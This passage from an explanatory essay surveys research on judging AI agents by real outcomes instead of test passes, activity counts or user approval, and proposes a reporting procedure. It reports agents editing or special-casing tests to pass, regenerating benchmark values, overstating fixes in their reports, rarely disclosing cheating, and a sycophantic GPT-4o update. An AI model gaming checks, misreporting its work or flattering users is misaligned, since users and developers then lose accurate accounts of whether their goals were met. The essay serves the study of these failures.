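In a larger follow-up by METR (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Even after METR allowed for inconsistent reviewing, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually get to revise. METR doesn't treat the gap between passing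 the tests and being accepted as a limit on what the models could do.

These results show that tests are an incomplete measure, but agents may write untidy code because they don't know a project's standards, not because they are aiming at the tests. In a closer study of what agents do with a request, by Heiner and colleagues, senior engineers wrote 60 tasks, each with a deliberately incomplete request, such as "make this faster", and a hidden list of criteria. An AI grader runs the code and reads the agent's transcript and final report. Of the 374 criteria that can fail an attempt, 54 per cent concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent claimed to have run a check that it hadn't.

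In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2 per cent of its attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol 33.9 per cent, while 13 of the 19 models passed less than a fifth. Every task began from a place where a leading model had failed, so the models would pass more often on ordinary work. The individual cases are more informative. One user asked for a feature in a charity app that would let people split a donation between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built it, and 267 tests passed. But the app could already split donations, and the agent had come across the code that did it. The session was productive by any count of work done, but it left the project with two systems for the same job.

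In another task, the same model began its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" although known problems remained. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed less but reported exactly what it had fixed and what it could not fix without the data. The criteria favoured Sonnet, and a user deciding whether to rely on the labels would probably have preferred it too.

### When the tests contradict the request

An agent can also pass a test in a way that defeats the test's purpose. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes an agent told to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The agent regenerated the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. The store became six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it would be useless for real data.

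In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents violate instructions to pass tests. They took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions imply that a function should return 4, the changed test requires 5. They told the agents to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Since an agent could pass only by violating the instructions, its pass rate measured how often it cheated.

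GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of realistic tasks with one altered value, but on only 2.9 per cent of short, self-contained problems altered in the same way. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected the test and returned the output needed to pass.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced cheating in some settings. On short problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent under a loose prompt to 1 per cent under the strictest one. Strict wording did much less on the realistic tasks. When the researchers let agents hand those tasks back to a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed far less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks.

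This is a very clear case of substitution, because the prompt already contained the better measure. Whether the user would find out depends on the agent's report. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which also used impossible coding tasks, three models cheated in 264 episodes and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of them. After cheating, a report that all tests pass is true only in a narrow sense. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 per cent of its episodes, yet it never endorsed a shortcut when the researchers gave it written dilemmas.

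The newest models cheat much less in this blatant way. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ran 60 episodes with each of 44 model versions. The cheating rate fell from 100 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) to about 13 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026). On a standard coding benchmark, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) classed 71 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 104 passes as violations, but none of GPT-6 Astra's 96. It also classed 36 of Claude Fable 5's 49 passes as violations, compared with 4 of 36 for its successor, Fable 5.1.

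Developers may have reduced this kind of cheating so quickly because it is easy to score. It is much harder to train an assistant not to build a feature that already exists, because building a duplicate breaks no rule and fails no test.

### Activity and approval

Counts of activity can mislead whole companies as well as single users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. A manager who looked only at activity would have greatly overestimated the benefit. The study measured people working with AI, so it is not evidence about which measure an assistant chooses.

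The user's approval also has limits as a measure, though it seems better than activity because it comes from the person whose goal it is. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial had liked it.

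Afterwards, OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before releases and to blocking a model over concerns about its behaviour even when user trials looked good. The second commitment matters more, because it lets OpenAI put its judgment about the goal ahead of a favourable measurement.

A user's approval also reflects only what the user can see. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) had AI agents help simulated school staff and parents set school start times. One agent suggested letting some schools go without a start time. The simulated principal couldn't spot the mistake and agreed, and the agent rewrote its model to leave one school out. Similarly, a parent who gives a thumbs-up on the day they sign a lease is approving only a floor plan and a timetable.

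### A procedure for checking the work

An assistant can guard against all this with a few steps, the last of which is for its developers.

1. Before the work starts, the assistant and the user agree what would show that each objective had been met, and when anyone could observe it.
2. If the assistant finds that it can pass a check only by missing the goal, it stops and says so.
3. When it finishes, it lists each objective as met, unmet or unknown beside any count of work done.
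4. Later, it asks how things turned out.
5. Developers score the assistant on preferences that a test user holds but hasn't stated.

For flat B, the record might look like this:

| Objective | Evidence agreed beforehand | When the agent signs the lease | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Monthly cost with all charges, at most €1,200 | Met: €1,190 | Met |
| Undisturbed sleep | At most three disturbed nights a month | Unknown: the bedroom faces a courtyard, but nobody has slept there | Unmet: seven nights, because of a washing machine upstairs |
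| Evenings with the child | Home by 18:30 on four working days out of five | Unknown: 18:20 by the timetable | Met |
| The child's safety | A lock on every window | Unmet: one lock is missing | Met: the landlord has fitted one |

The parent learns none of this from a summary like "Twelve landlords, three viewings, one lease." At signing, only one of the four entries in the table is "met", which looks bad for a good flat but is accurate. An agent that had promised to count disturbed nights also can't report the courtyard as a success.

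Separate experiments support these steps, but nobody has tested the steps together. ImpossibleBench supports giving agents a way to stop, at least for some models. The fraud-labelling case illustrates the value of reporting what remains undone.

The best evidence for asking later comes from Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*. They gave agents a memory for each simulated user's tastes, then changed those tastes partway through. In the shopping tests after the change, agents that could only ask questions before acting chose correctly 56.0 per cent of the time, compared with 66.9 per cent for agents that only received corrections after a mistake and 70.3 per cent for agents that had both.

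In a set of household tasks, agents that could only ask questions beforehand ended up doing worse than agents with no memory. Once they had noted a preference, they saw no reason to ask about it again, so they kept acting on outdated notes. These agents ran on GPT-4o, and a newer model might ask again sooner. But any model needs a reason to doubt its notes before it will ask about them, while a follow-up after the work doesn't depend on such doubt.

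### Scoring an assistant on hidden preferences

Developers can compare two assistants using simulated users with hidden preferences, because waiting for thousands of real tenants to move in would take too long. CoShop does this for recommendations. *AcCoRD* extends the method to finished purchases and bookings, and reports completion separately from success.

It has 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios. A language model plays the user and reveals each preference only under set conditions. The user reveals some preferences if the agent asks and relaxes others if the agent reports difficulty. Some can't be met at all, so the agent has to discover this and negotiate an alternative. Others don't exist until the agent mentions a relevant fact, as when a traveller learns that one flight includes a meal and decides that they want a meal.

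| Model | Shopping: completed | Shopping: every preference met | Travel: completed | Travel: every preference met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% | 17% | 96% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93% | 20% | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 16% | 91% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 95% | 25% | 98% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 26% | 100% | 21% |

Most of these agents complete nearly all their tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 93 per cent of its shopping tasks, but in the typical completed task it sent the user no messages, so it could hardly have learned what the user had withheld.

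"Every preference met" is a harsh measure, however. Travel scenarios have about 11 preferences each. If an agent had an independent 81 per cent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 11 only about 10 per cent of the time (0.81¹¹ ≈ 0.10). Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.81 on its completed trips, so its users mostly got what they wanted. Developers should report the average as well as the strict figure.

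The breakdown by type of preference is more useful than either. In shopping, the agents scored between 0.71 and 0.80 on firm preferences that a question would reveal, but only 0.09 to 0.23 on those that a new fact would trigger. Prompting the agents to consider their uncertainty before each action did not consistently improve results. With that prompt, Llama's completion rate for travel fell from 96 to 23 per cent because Llama asked so many questions that it ran out of turns. Since an assistant can also fail by not finishing, the score should include completion alongside other measures.

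Drossman and colleagues use hidden preferences to test how much a conversation contributes. Their agents assign each of ten San Francisco schools to one of three start times, which allows 59,049 schedules. There are 436 simulated users, each with a hidden formula for how good a schedule is:

U = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃

f₁ is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on when the user's own school starts. f₂ is 1 if the largest number of pupils starting at the same time stays below the user's limit, which keeps bus costs down, and otherwise 0. f₃ does the same for the average change from current start times. The weights add up to 1. A schedule's score is its U divided by the highest U that any schedule could reach for that user.

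Suppose a principal wants the latest start time and gives it a weight of 0.5, with 0.3 for the limit on pupils and 0.2 for the limit on changed start times. A schedule that gives the school the middle slot, meets the limit on pupils and changes too many start times has a U of 0.25 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.55. If the best possible schedule has a U of 0.8, the score is 0.55 / 0.8, or about 0.69.

| How the agent and user interacted | Average score | Reached the best possible score |
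|---|---|---|
| Not at all (starting schedule) | 0.56 | 8.3% |
| One message and one reply | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| The same, with the user told to share everything | 0.75 | 26.3% |
| Full conversation | 0.93 | 65.1% |

Even users who tried to say everything at once left things out, because they often noticed what mattered only when they saw a schedule that lacked it. But the size of the improvement may not carry over to real people. The simulated users had a tool that revealed whether a schedule was the best possible for them, which no real user has. The researchers also scored each conversation by its best schedule, so longer conversations had more chances to produce a good one.

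In roughly a third of the conversations, the user stopped before reaching the best schedule, either because they were satisfied or because they couldn't see how to improve theirs. A satisfaction survey would have recorded some of these conversations as successes.

Agents that all produced schedules also differed when measured against the hidden formulas. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, an agent set up like an ordinary chatbot found the best schedule for 31.4 per cent of users, while one given a description of the problem and a fixed set of tools found it for 65.1 per cent. With GPT-5 the figures were 44.7 and 63.3 per cent, so a better model closed part of the gap.

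A hidden formula is still somebody's guess at what users want. If whoever writes it forgets to include sleep, for example, every assistant can score well without considering it. Developers should base the formula on preferences from interviews with real users, or on complaints from people who have already made the decision.

### When outcomes arrive late and are noisy

The obvious objection to judging work by its outcome is that the outcome comes too late to help and depends partly on luck. A noisy new neighbour could ruin the parent's nights even in a well-chosen flat. By contrast, an assistant can check immediately and exactly whether it has completed a task.

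Old outcomes can at least provide quick tests for new work. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of changes to open-source software. In each pair, the first change did its job but introduced a defect, and a later one repaired it, a median of 88 days afterwards. The researchers gave agents only the original task, then ran the tests from the later repair on the agents' work, so a single test run could check for the defect.

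Across 11 models, the agents completed the original task in 60.7 per cent of attempts, but they completed it and avoided the later defect in only 14.8 per cent. About three quarters of the attempts that passed the original tests therefore had the defect, so passing those tests was poor evidence that the code would avoid later problems. Human developers had introduced every one of these defects and reviewers had missed them, so the result doesn't show that agents are more careless than people. Five of the models also attempted the repairs with a description of the defect and succeeded 91.2 per cent of the time, so they were usually able to fix the defects but hadn't noticed them.

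Patel and colleagues tried two remedies on three models. One was prompting the agent to consider problems the request didn't mention, and the other was having it review its own finished work.

| | Usual prompt | Prompt to consider unstated problems | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol: completed the task | 84% | 83% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: also avoided the defect | 18% | 32% | 24% |
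| Claude Opus 5: completed the task | 78% | 75% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5: also avoided the defect | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5: completed the task | 60% | 45% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5: also avoided the defect | 17% | 14% | 18% |

For the two stronger models, the prompt helped a lot and had little downside. The review was riskier, because the agents sometimes broke working code while looking for further problems. An assistant that reviews its own work should repeat the original checks afterwards.

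Noise in reviewers' judgments is a smaller problem than it seems because it can be measured. The maintainers in METR's follow-up also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68, which raised a raw rate of 34 per cent to 50 per cent.

Random noise also shrinks as the sample grows. If a developer asks 100 randomly chosen tenants whether they sleep well and 60 say yes, the share of all tenants who would say yes is probably between 50% and 70%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem if most of the people asked reply. A count of signed leases has no sampling error, but even a count of a million leases wouldn't measure how well tenants sleep.

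A single outcome is weak evidence about whether the assistant chose well, but the parent can still act on it, for example by asking the neighbour to run the washing machine before ten. The assistant can use it too. If several tenants in flats that face a courtyard report noise from upstairs, the assistant should treat a courtyard as a weaker sign of quiet and ask the next landlord about the ceiling.
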